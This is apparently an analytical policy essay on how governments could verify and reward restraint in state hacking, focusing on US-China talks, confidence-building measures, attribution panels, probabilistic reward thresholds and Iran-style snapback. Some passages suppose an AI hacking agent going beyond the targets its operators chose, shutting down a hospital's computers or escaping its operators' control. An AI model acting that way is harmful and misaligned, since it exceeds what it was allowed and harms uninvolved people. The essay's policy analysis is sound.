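One philosophical argument is that these problems don't rule out a treaty on cyber weapons, because deterrence requires much of the same information. Opponents of a treaty usually say that nobody could verify it and that governments should rely on deterrence instead. But a government that threatens to retaliate has to know who was behind an event, and whether it was an attack, a spying operation or a mistake. If it cannot tell, its threats are as weak as the treaty would be.

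Written rules could reduce some of that uncertainty, since a state that breaks an agreed rule cannot claim that the law was unclear. On this view, having an agreed rule matters more than exactly what it prohibits. A treaty would need to give states a reason to join, set rules they can carry out with current technology, supply enough credible information to reduce doubt, and impose serious consequences for violations. It would not need to detect every violation.

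The best precedent for this argument is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any system of verification. An attempt to add disclosure and inspections failed in 2001. Most members seem to have complied, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, which is the best evidence against the argument.

The argument is less useful for a conditional deal, for two reasons. It covers operations meant to cause serious harm but not espionage or the theft of trade secrets, so a convention of that kind would not protect the pump maker's designs. It also defends a treaty in which states exchange promises. A government that signs an unverifiable promise may lose little if the other side cheats, but one that eases export controls in return for such a promise has given something up, so the case for doing that is much weaker.

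### The naval agreement of 1972

Diplomats looking for a model often mention the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their warships and aircraft had harassed one another and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks, but it did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

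The Incidents at Sea Agreement suited ships for reasons that don't apply to hacking. A destroyer flies a flag, so there is rarely any doubt about who came too close. Neither navy wanted a collision, whereas most intrusions are deliberate and the state behind them wants the other side not to notice. The navies also gave each other advance notice of dangerous exercises, which did them little harm, but hackers who announced an intrusion beforehand would never get in. Navies command their own ships, while the victims of hacking are mostly private companies and the hackers may be contractors or civilian spies.

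Rules for avoiding accidents might still suit some AI-enabled operations, because an agent could go beyond the targets its operators chose, which neither government would want. The yearly meeting is also worth copying because officers who understood the work discussed specific cases in private, which is easier than defending an accusation in public.

### Contact points, warnings and requests for help

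Confidence-building measures are practical steps, such as sharing information and warnings, that make states more predictable to one another. European states and the superpowers developed them during the Cold War, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted 16 for cyberspace in 2013 and 2016. The UN opened a worldwide directory of contact points in 2024.

Helene Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, published by Interface, examines how far governments carry out such measures in six organisations, including the OSCE, the UN and the main regional bodies of the Americas, West Africa and the wider region around South-East Asia. Pleil concludes that the measures were easier to draft than to implement, because negotiators looked for wording that everyone could accept and left the details for later. Some measures are in active use and others are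 at an early stage. Those that call for a concrete product, such as the name of a contact, are the easiest to monitor, and regional secretariats often publish progress on them. There is little public information about many of the others.

Pleil separates steps that governments take explicitly to carry out a measure from national policies that happen to serve the same purpose, such as publishing a cybersecurity strategy. Counting only the explicit steps would miss useful work, but counting those policies too could make a government look more committed than it is. She also thinks the habit of talking has value that a list of outputs would not record. That may be right for preventing a crisis, but a reviewer deciding on a reward needs written evidence.

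| Measure | What goes on record | How a state could comply and keep hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | A name and number that either side can test | The person who answers knows nothing about the spies' work |
| Exchange of strategies | A document | The document leaves out the offensive units |
| Warning | Its date and content | The state warns only about criminals |
| Request for help | The request, the reply and the time between them | The state helps with every case except its own |
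| Joint investigation | Findings that both sides accept | The state agrees only to cases in which it is innocent |

Of the evidence that both sides might share, records of requests for help come closest to a measurement. Suppose the pump maker's government sends 20 requests in a year, 12 about ordinary criminals and eight about groups that it links to the other state. If the other state answers all 12 and none of the eight, its overall response rate is 60%, which could pass for decent cooperation. That pattern doesn't prove that the state directs the eight groups, but an innocent government could easily dispel the suspicion by answering those requests too. The ministers who reviewed the 2015 agreement would have needed this breakdown, because they were assessing the speed and quality of replies.

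A government that asks about a server also reveals that it has found the server. If the hackers work for the other side, they will stop using it, so it would be sensible to ask mostly about old cases.

At worst, the contact through whom a state seeks evidence is also a suspect. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers' unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime. The hackers' employers could have learned what American investigators knew from any FBI request that reached the unit.

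Hotlines have a mixed record too. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed on several lines for cyber incidents, one of them through the centres that exchange nuclear notifications. The Obama administration reportedly used that one in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, months after Russian hackers had stolen the Democrats' emails. The message got through, but Washington could not tell from the hotline whether Moscow acted on it. China sometimes doesn't answer at all, as in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

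Joint investigations work best between friendly states. After Iranian hackers attacked the Albanian government in 2022, Albania let the FBI examine its systems, and American agencies published what they found. A hacked ministry seems very unlikely to invite investigators from the country it suspects, because they would learn how its network is built and what its defenders can detect.

### An international body for attribution

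A standing body could make accusations more credible to both sides. Proposals differ mainly over whether governments should belong to it. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could investigate attacks and publish evidence about which states were responsible. The same year researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of technical and academic experts with no formal government members, because they thought government membership would bias it.

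A body to gather evidence would have drawbacks with or without governments as members. Without them, it would depend on the same companies whose customers, offices and home countries already skew the record, and Beijing would probably regard a consortium of mostly Western experts as another Western accuser. A body of governments could ask its members for intelligence, but they would hesitate to share secrets with a panel that included their rivals. If it also worked by consensus, an accused member could block its findings.

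States have used a majority vote to get around a veto on investigating chemical weapons attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's joint mechanism for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give that job to the organisation that already monitored the treaty, and in April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. A majority vote can therefore produce an official verdict, but it cannot make the accused accept it. The investigators also had soil samples and bomb fragments, whereas the best evidence in a hacking case may be an intercepted phone call that the state holding it will never share.

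A bilateral deal could use a smaller body. Each government would name two experts, the four would choose a chair, and the panel would examine only intrusions into the listed utilities. It could also leave open who ordered an intrusion, since establishing that usually depends on secret intelligence. In the invented case of the pump maker, analysts were 80% sure that one group was responsible and, if so, 80% sure of its country. They were therefore 64% sure of both claims together, but about 45% sure once the government's role was included. The panel's narrower finding would be more likely to be right. The agreement would have to specify whether a finding about the country was enough for a state to lose its reward.

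The main objection to any such panel is delay. If it took a year to examine a case that had taken two years to surface, either the reward would have been given long before the panel finished, or the state would have waited three years for it.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss sharing information about AI. One American proposal was for AI labs to police themselves and share information on attacks directed by AI. This has some appeal because labs see things that victims cannot, and FireEye's Christopher Porter made a similar case for private reporting after 2015. But labs cannot see what hackers do with models they run themselves. A Chinese lab would also have to tell foreigners about customers who might work for its own government, even though Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. American labs with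 defence contracts would face a milder version of the same conflict. Companies might share information about criminals freely but leave out the cases that matter for a deal between states.

China's interest lay more in American export controls on advanced chips. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024.

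Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a dialogue and a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts published by the White House and China's State Council, which differ slightly.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
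| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions hacking, AI labs or export controls, and neither defines "incident", which clearly does not mean an entry in a dataset here. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same terms as the Chinese text, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

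The governments also described the purpose differently afterwards. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Xinhua, said Beijing was willing to keep talking through the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant at the September summit to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

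A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Officials had still not said publicly who would run the channel or what an alert would lead to.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test the détente. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November and talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls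 unresolved. That day, Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent reported only one AI result. He told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By his account, this went further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would hardly constrain hacking, because few governments would call stealing files a major military operation, and people chose the targets and approved the key steps in the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

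In his account, Bessent mentioned neither a second round of the dialogue nor the opening of the channel. The talks at Shenzhen may have counted as the promised November exchange, or that exchange may have taken place quietly or been delayed. In the same interview he said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead. He did not describe any way for the two governments to examine this complaint together.

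### What the channel could show

As Bessent describes it, the channel is for serious incidents involving a country's own models. The contractor's 40 intrusions would never be reported through it, because the model did what the contractor wanted and so, from that government's point of view, nothing went wrong.

Suppose instead that the contractor's AI agent had strayed from the manufacturers into a hospital and shut down its computers. The contractor's government might send a warning to limit the damage, but doing so would reveal the operation. It could also stay silent, or report that a model had escaped its operators' control without saying who the operators were. A channel for reporting accidents also lets a state claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and the victim would need independent evidence to check that claim. A year without alerts would not be evidence of restraint, since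 it could mean that hackers were careful, that officials stayed silent, or that no accidents happened.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need a crisis line in an emergency. For measurement, this would mainly provide a record of how quickly each side answers. Test messages could establish a normal reply time. If a government usually replied in two hours but left a question about an intrusion at a water utility unanswered for three weeks, reviewers would learn something about its willingness to cooperate, but not who carried out the intrusion.

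The messages themselves might be the channel's most useful product. Both governments would hold the same dated copy of each one, so neither could later dispute that a warning had arrived. This matters for promises that depend on what a government knew. China promised in 2015 not to "knowingly support" commercial theft, and one of the UN norms covers states that knowingly let others use their territory. A government that has received the address of a hacker's server and the name of the company behind it can no longer say that it did not know. If the company's intrusions continued for months, the warning would be strong evidence against the government, whether or not it had ordered them.

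For that to happen, the two governments would have to widen the channel to cover intrusions as well as accidents with AI models, and agree on a deadline for replies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

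## Deciding when the evidence justifies a reward

Even with honest counts and dated warnings, a government will never be certain that its rival has held back. It still has to decide whether to grant the reward, based on how likely restraint is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### From evidence to a decision

Suppose officials start with a 0.3 probability, called a *prior*, that the other state is holding back. A year after the promise, the number of public incidents has fallen. The officials think the probability of such a fall is 0.8 if the state is holding back, since chance can hide real restraint when counts are small. They put it at 0.3 if the state is not holding back, because counts also fall when hackers hide better or companies publish less.

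To combine these invented figures, imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The state is holding back in 300 of them, and the count falls in 240 of those. In the other 700 the state is hacking as usual, and the count falls in 210. The count therefore falls in 450 cases, and the state is holding back in 240 of them. When officials see a fall, their estimate of the probability that the state is holding back rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

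| Cases that remain | State holding back | State not holding back | Chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| After one indicator falls | 240 | 210 | 0.53 |
| After a second, independent one falls | 192 | 63 | 0.75 |
| After one falls, if the state games it | 240 | 490 | 0.33 |
| After two fall, if the state games both | 192 | 343 | 0.36 |

Suppose also that a wrong reward does twice as much harm as a right one does good. If officials granted the reward after a fall in one indicator, they would gain 240 units from the right decisions and lose 420 from the wrong ones. After falls in two indicators, they would gain 192 and lose 126. Gains and losses are equal when the chance of restraint is two thirds, so the reward is justified only after falls in two indicators. More generally, if a wrong reward does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good,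 the threshold is *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

The last two rows assume that a state not holding back uses contractors, private AI models or similar tactics to make a fall more likely, which raises the probability of a fall from 0.3 to 0.7. Two falls then leave the estimate at 0.36, and officials would need twelve falling indicators to pass two thirds.

They would do better with one measure that is hard to game, such as random searches of protected utilities. In the earlier example, investigators who searched 20 of 100 utilities a year had about a 12% chance of missing all 10 footholds two years running. If a state that had withdrawn would always pass, two clean years would raise the estimated probability of withdrawal from 0.3 to 0.78. If a cheating state kept only three footholds, the estimate would rise only to 0.45.

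The second indicator also has to be independent. If both counts rely on the same security company, both will fall if that company loses customers. Suppose that once the first has fallen, the second falls with a probability of 0.9 if the state is holding back and 0.7 if it is not. The estimate then reaches only 0.60. Officials must also take into account indicators that do not fall. If one falls and an independent one of the same strength does not, the estimate drops to 0.25, below where it started.

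The 0.3 chance of a fall without restraint can come from the historical record. If the count fell by as much in three of the last ten years, with no promise in force, 0.3 is a reasonable estimate, although with so few years the true figure could easily be 0.1 or 0.6. The prior probability of restraint is more a matter of opinion. Officials who start at 0.5 would grant the reward after one fall, while colleagues who start at 0.1 would still refuse it after two. They need to settle this disagreement among themselves before signing, then write the resulting rule into the agreement, where the other side can read it. The rule might require that both named indicators fall and that investigators have not traced any intrusion at a listed utility to the state.

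### Which rewards need how much evidence

The threshold depends on the reward. The costs in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes the same prior and ungamed indicators as before.

| Reward | Can the government take it back? | Cost of a wrong reward, compared with the gain from a right one | Chance of restraint needed | Falls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Yes, at once | A quarter | 0.20 | None |
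| Delaying new sanctions for six months | Yes, when the delay ends | Half | 0.33 | One |
| Suspending existing sanctions | Yes, but not the money earned meanwhile | Twice | 0.67 | Two |
| Taking companies off an export blacklist | In part, since they can stockpile | Four times | 0.80 | Three |
| Advanced chips | No | Nine times | 0.90 | Four |

Falls in three independent indicators of hacking bring the estimate to 0.89, just short of the threshold for chips. Few governments will have a fourth indicator, so in practice advanced chips are too large a reward for this kind of evidence. Renting out computing power in a foreign data centre is easier to reverse because the owner can cut off the customer in a day, though the customer would keep any AI model it had already trained there. But Washington has recently restricted such rentals.

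A reward also has to be worth something to the state that receives it. Imran Khalid argues in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that Washington gained nothing from its last big chip concession. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, but Beijing told customs agents not to admit the chips and Chinese firms to hold their orders. Chris McGuire, who led AI and China policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, has nearly the opposite concern. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that Beijing still believes it can overtake the United States in AI and will not accept limits on the technology until it gives up that hope. He is discussing a treaty on AI development, not hacking, but his argument implies that selling China better chips would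 make Beijing slower to accept a deal.

Washington already grants some of the rewards that are easier to give without asking for anything measurable in return. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials from several agencies had approved adding these companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It could have offered the same delay for six months at a time, on condition that Chinese hackers stayed out of named utilities.

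Each reward should be tied to a single promise. *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace* (Atkins, 2021) describes how the United States threatened China with economic penalties in 2018 to stop commercial hacking, but attached the same penalties to more than 100 other trade demands, so Beijing could not tell which concession would bring relief. Atkins also lists reassurance among the conditions for a threat to work, meaning that the other state must believe it will face no penalty while it holds back.

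### How sanctions relief worked for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA) tied sanctions relief to inspectors' findings and set out how to withdraw that relief. Negotiators knew that Russia or China could veto a later UN Security Council resolution to reimpose sanctions, so they designed a procedure, known as snapback, in which a veto would restore the sanctions.

According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), the process begins when a party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it doesn't, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions return automatically. Any permanent member can therefore end the relief, even if every other member wants to keep it.

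France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran reached a new agreement with the inspectors, but it set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

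That was three weeks before the snapback power expired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), inspectors had been reporting since July 2019 that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, so withdrawal came more than six years after the first of these findings. The procedure was quick, but governments took years to decide to use it.

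The United States, which had granted the reward, broke the arrangement first. It left the deal and restored its sanctions 14 months before those findings began. Iran then argued that it was no longer receiving the benefits it was owed, and exceeded one limit after another. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but the remaining parties replied that it had no right to do so because it had left the deal. A state considering a hacking deal will remember this and may discount any reward that the next president can cancel.

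Automatic withdrawal also did not guarantee enforcement. Russia and China call the return of the sanctions illegal. On 9 September 2026, the board of the inspectors' agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. The next day, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the two countries opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions. A week later, they vetoed an extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. According to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, the Council had never approved the panel's members.

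A bilateral hacking deal would avoid part of this problem, because Washington can cancel its own licences without anyone's vote. If allies had eased their controls too, each would have to agree to restore its own.

### Stages, review dates and withdrawal

The most useful idea to borrow from snapback is that the reward ends unless somebody acts to keep it. A government that wanted to overlook a breach to protect a summit would have to sign a renewal and state its reasons. Officials could still sign in bad faith, but an inspector could compare the renewal with the agencies' dated findings. Short terms are normal in American dealings with China. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months in September 2026.

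A short term for the reward does not mean a short period for judging conduct. The end-of-year review missed the break-in at the pump maker, so reviewers should look again at each earlier year every time they meet. For a promise to stay out of named utilities and stop stealing trade secrets, the schedule might look like this:

1. **At signing**, the two sides start talks. Nobody has any evidence yet, and talks need none.
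2. **After one year**, if the first indicator has fallen, the rewarding government delays new sanctions for six months at a time. Many of that year's break-ins are still unknown, so the evidence supports only a small reward.
3. **After two years**, reviewers judge the first year again, now with at least 12 months of late reports. If a second indicator agrees, the government suspends some existing sanctions for a year.
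4. **After four years**, reviewers can judge whether the hidden access that defenders keep finding predates the promise. Only then would the government consider taking companies off a blacklist.

Four years is a long time for a politician, and a state that has held back may decide that the reward will never come. Skipping a stage would be risky, though, because some discoveries of pre-positioned access took more than four years to become public. The small rewards in the first two years are partly meant to keep the state interested.

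Splitting an irreversible reward into batches gives less protection the longer a breach goes undetected. Suppose a government ships 100,000 chips in eight equal quarterly batches, and the other state breaks its promise on the day the first batch leaves. If the breach is discovered after 11 months, four batches, or 50,000 chips, will have shipped. If discovery takes 22 months, the shortest delay among the discoveries of pre-positioned access, all eight will have shipped.

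A state could also behave well until it receives the largest reward and then resume hacking. The government should therefore not let any reward it can take back become permanent on a fixed date. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal had an expiry date that Iran could have waited for. The government should keep the power to withdraw these rewards for several years after the promise ends, because break-ins from the final months will surface only once it is over.

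A reward should not end automatically when the number of incidents passes a threshold, because chance alone would eventually push the number over it. Suppose a state halves its hacking, now averages 10 public incidents a year, and loses its reward in any year with more than 15. Even if the incidents are independent, that happens in about 5% of years, so a state that kept to its lower rate would have a 22% chance of losing its reward within five years. A rise in incidents could instead start an inquiry, and the reward would end only if an intrusion were traced to the state.

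### Who rules on a disputed breach

Under the Iran nuclear deal, inspectors reported facts and governments decided what to do about them. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's rules, quotes the clause that governs complaints. A party first takes its complaint to a commission of all the parties. If the outcome doesn't satisfy that party, it decides for itself whether the problem is "significant non-performance". If so, it can stop keeping its own commitments or go to the Security Council. Iran used the same clause to justify reducing its compliance after the United States left the deal.

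The commission stage could last up to 35 days, or longer if the parties extended it, and could include a non-binding opinion from a three-member advisory board. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the three European governments filed a complaint on 14 January 2020, and by 4 February the discussion had no end date. The text was also open to dispute over whether this stage was compulsory. A letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) sets out Russia's position that the Europeans had to exhaust it before going to the Council. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, held that they could skip it and advised them to do so, arguing that it wasted time.

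Security Council Report's summary of Iran's objections covers a dispute over whether the Europeans still had the right to complain, but none over the size of the stockpile. In a hacking case the two sides would also dispute the facts, so a small panel of experts from both sides would have to settle those before the rewarding government decided whether to end the reward. The agreement should say whether the panel stage is compulsory, set a deadline that neither side can extend alone, and suspend any new rewards until the panel reports. A guilty state would then gain little by stalling, but opponents of the deal could file weak complaints to hold up rewards, so the panel should be able to dismiss those within days.

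The accused state should have the same right to complain if the rewarding government stops paying. Without that right, the deal offers none of the reassurance that Atkins describes.

### Whether to condition rewards at all

The 2015 agreement with China is weak evidence that conditional rewards work, and it hardly tests staged rewards. Recorded Chinese intrusions fell around that time, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Beijing went on to make similar promises to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. But most of the fall came before the promise, and China got its summit before anyone could check its conduct. A reward that comes up for renewal does give a state a continuing reason to behave, because the state could lose it each time.

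*The Cyber Gap*, published in September 2026, proposes to make hacking the United States harder and more expensive. Ferren and colleagues base this strategy on four lines of work:

- **Visibility.** Washington would require large technology companies to share what they know, put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, and pass on threat information in real time.
- **Costs.** It would attack the infrastructure behind Chinese campaigns, carry out more court-approved takedowns, and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
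- **Resilience.** It would make technology vendors liable for insecure products, use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and set compulsory security standards for critical sectors.
- **Capacity.** It would rebuild the federal agencies that have to do all this.

This approach is attractive because much of it works whatever Beijing intends. Better equipment makes a water utility safer whether or not China has promised restraint, and nobody has to measure a rival's choices to install it. But Segal concedes in a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the report's 18 recommendations would burden industry and that some carry a real risk of Chinese retaliation. According to the report, Chinese hackers will also keep finding ways in.

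It is less certain that imposing costs works. Ferren and colleagues write that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without much reducing Beijing's capacity. They blame a lack of credible threats, and Peirce similarly argues that Beijing has to believe Washington will carry out its threats. Jason Healey and Jack Snyder doubt the theory itself. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), they review eight years of constant American operations against foreign hackers and think such a strategy is unlikely to bring long-term stability. Governments also let threats lapse when they have other worries. Vish, who favours imposing costs, recalls that Biden threatened Moscow over ransomware in 2021, that the war in Ukraine then took priority, and that attacks on American infrastructure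 had resurged by 2023.

Imposing costs and offering rewards are also more alike than the two camps suggest. Vish wants penalties that are "easy to turn on and off", and turning one off is a reward. To know when to lift a sanction, a government has to judge whether the hacking has stopped, which takes the same evidence as offering a reward. If the government never lifts the sanction, the sanction gives the other state no reason to stop. The two approaches still compete for the same tools, since Washington cannot tighten an export control as a penalty and ease it as a reward at the same time.

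Others favor talks alone. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Khalid wants the two governments to agree which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an AI system acts without orders. But he doubts that Beijing will bargain over technology it wants to develop for itself, particularly while American agencies are adopting AI for their own hacking.

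The main objection to offering talks is that they have been tried. Segal (2022) told a congressional commission that almost a decade of dialogue, combined with attempts to penalise China, had failed to change Chinese behaviour apart from a brief apparent success in 2015. That record counts against penalties as much as against talks. A better objection is that talks are a small concession only while governments give up nothing else to protect them. If Washington shelves sanctions to avoid upsetting a dialogue, Beijing gains a larger concession without promising anything.

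Governments could instead reward acts that anyone can see, such as arresting hackers, handing over a server's records or answering a request for help on time. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) supports part of this idea, arguing that accountability should include positive duties, such as helping others deal with incidents, as well as punishment for breaking rules. The European offer to Iran in 2025 also asked for specific steps that inspectors could confirm.

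Acts such as Russia's arrests of ransomware criminals avoid most of the problems of counting attacks, but they are poor evidence of restraint because a government can arrest freelancers while its own units carry on. If a state that is holding back makes such arrests with probability 0.5, and one that is not does so with probability 0.4, an arrest raises the estimated probability of restraint only from 0.30 to 0.35. An arrest may still be worth rewarding because it stops a criminal from carrying out attacks, but the reward should match the value of the arrest. If the reward is too generous, a government could gain by tolerating gangs so that it always has somebody to arrest.
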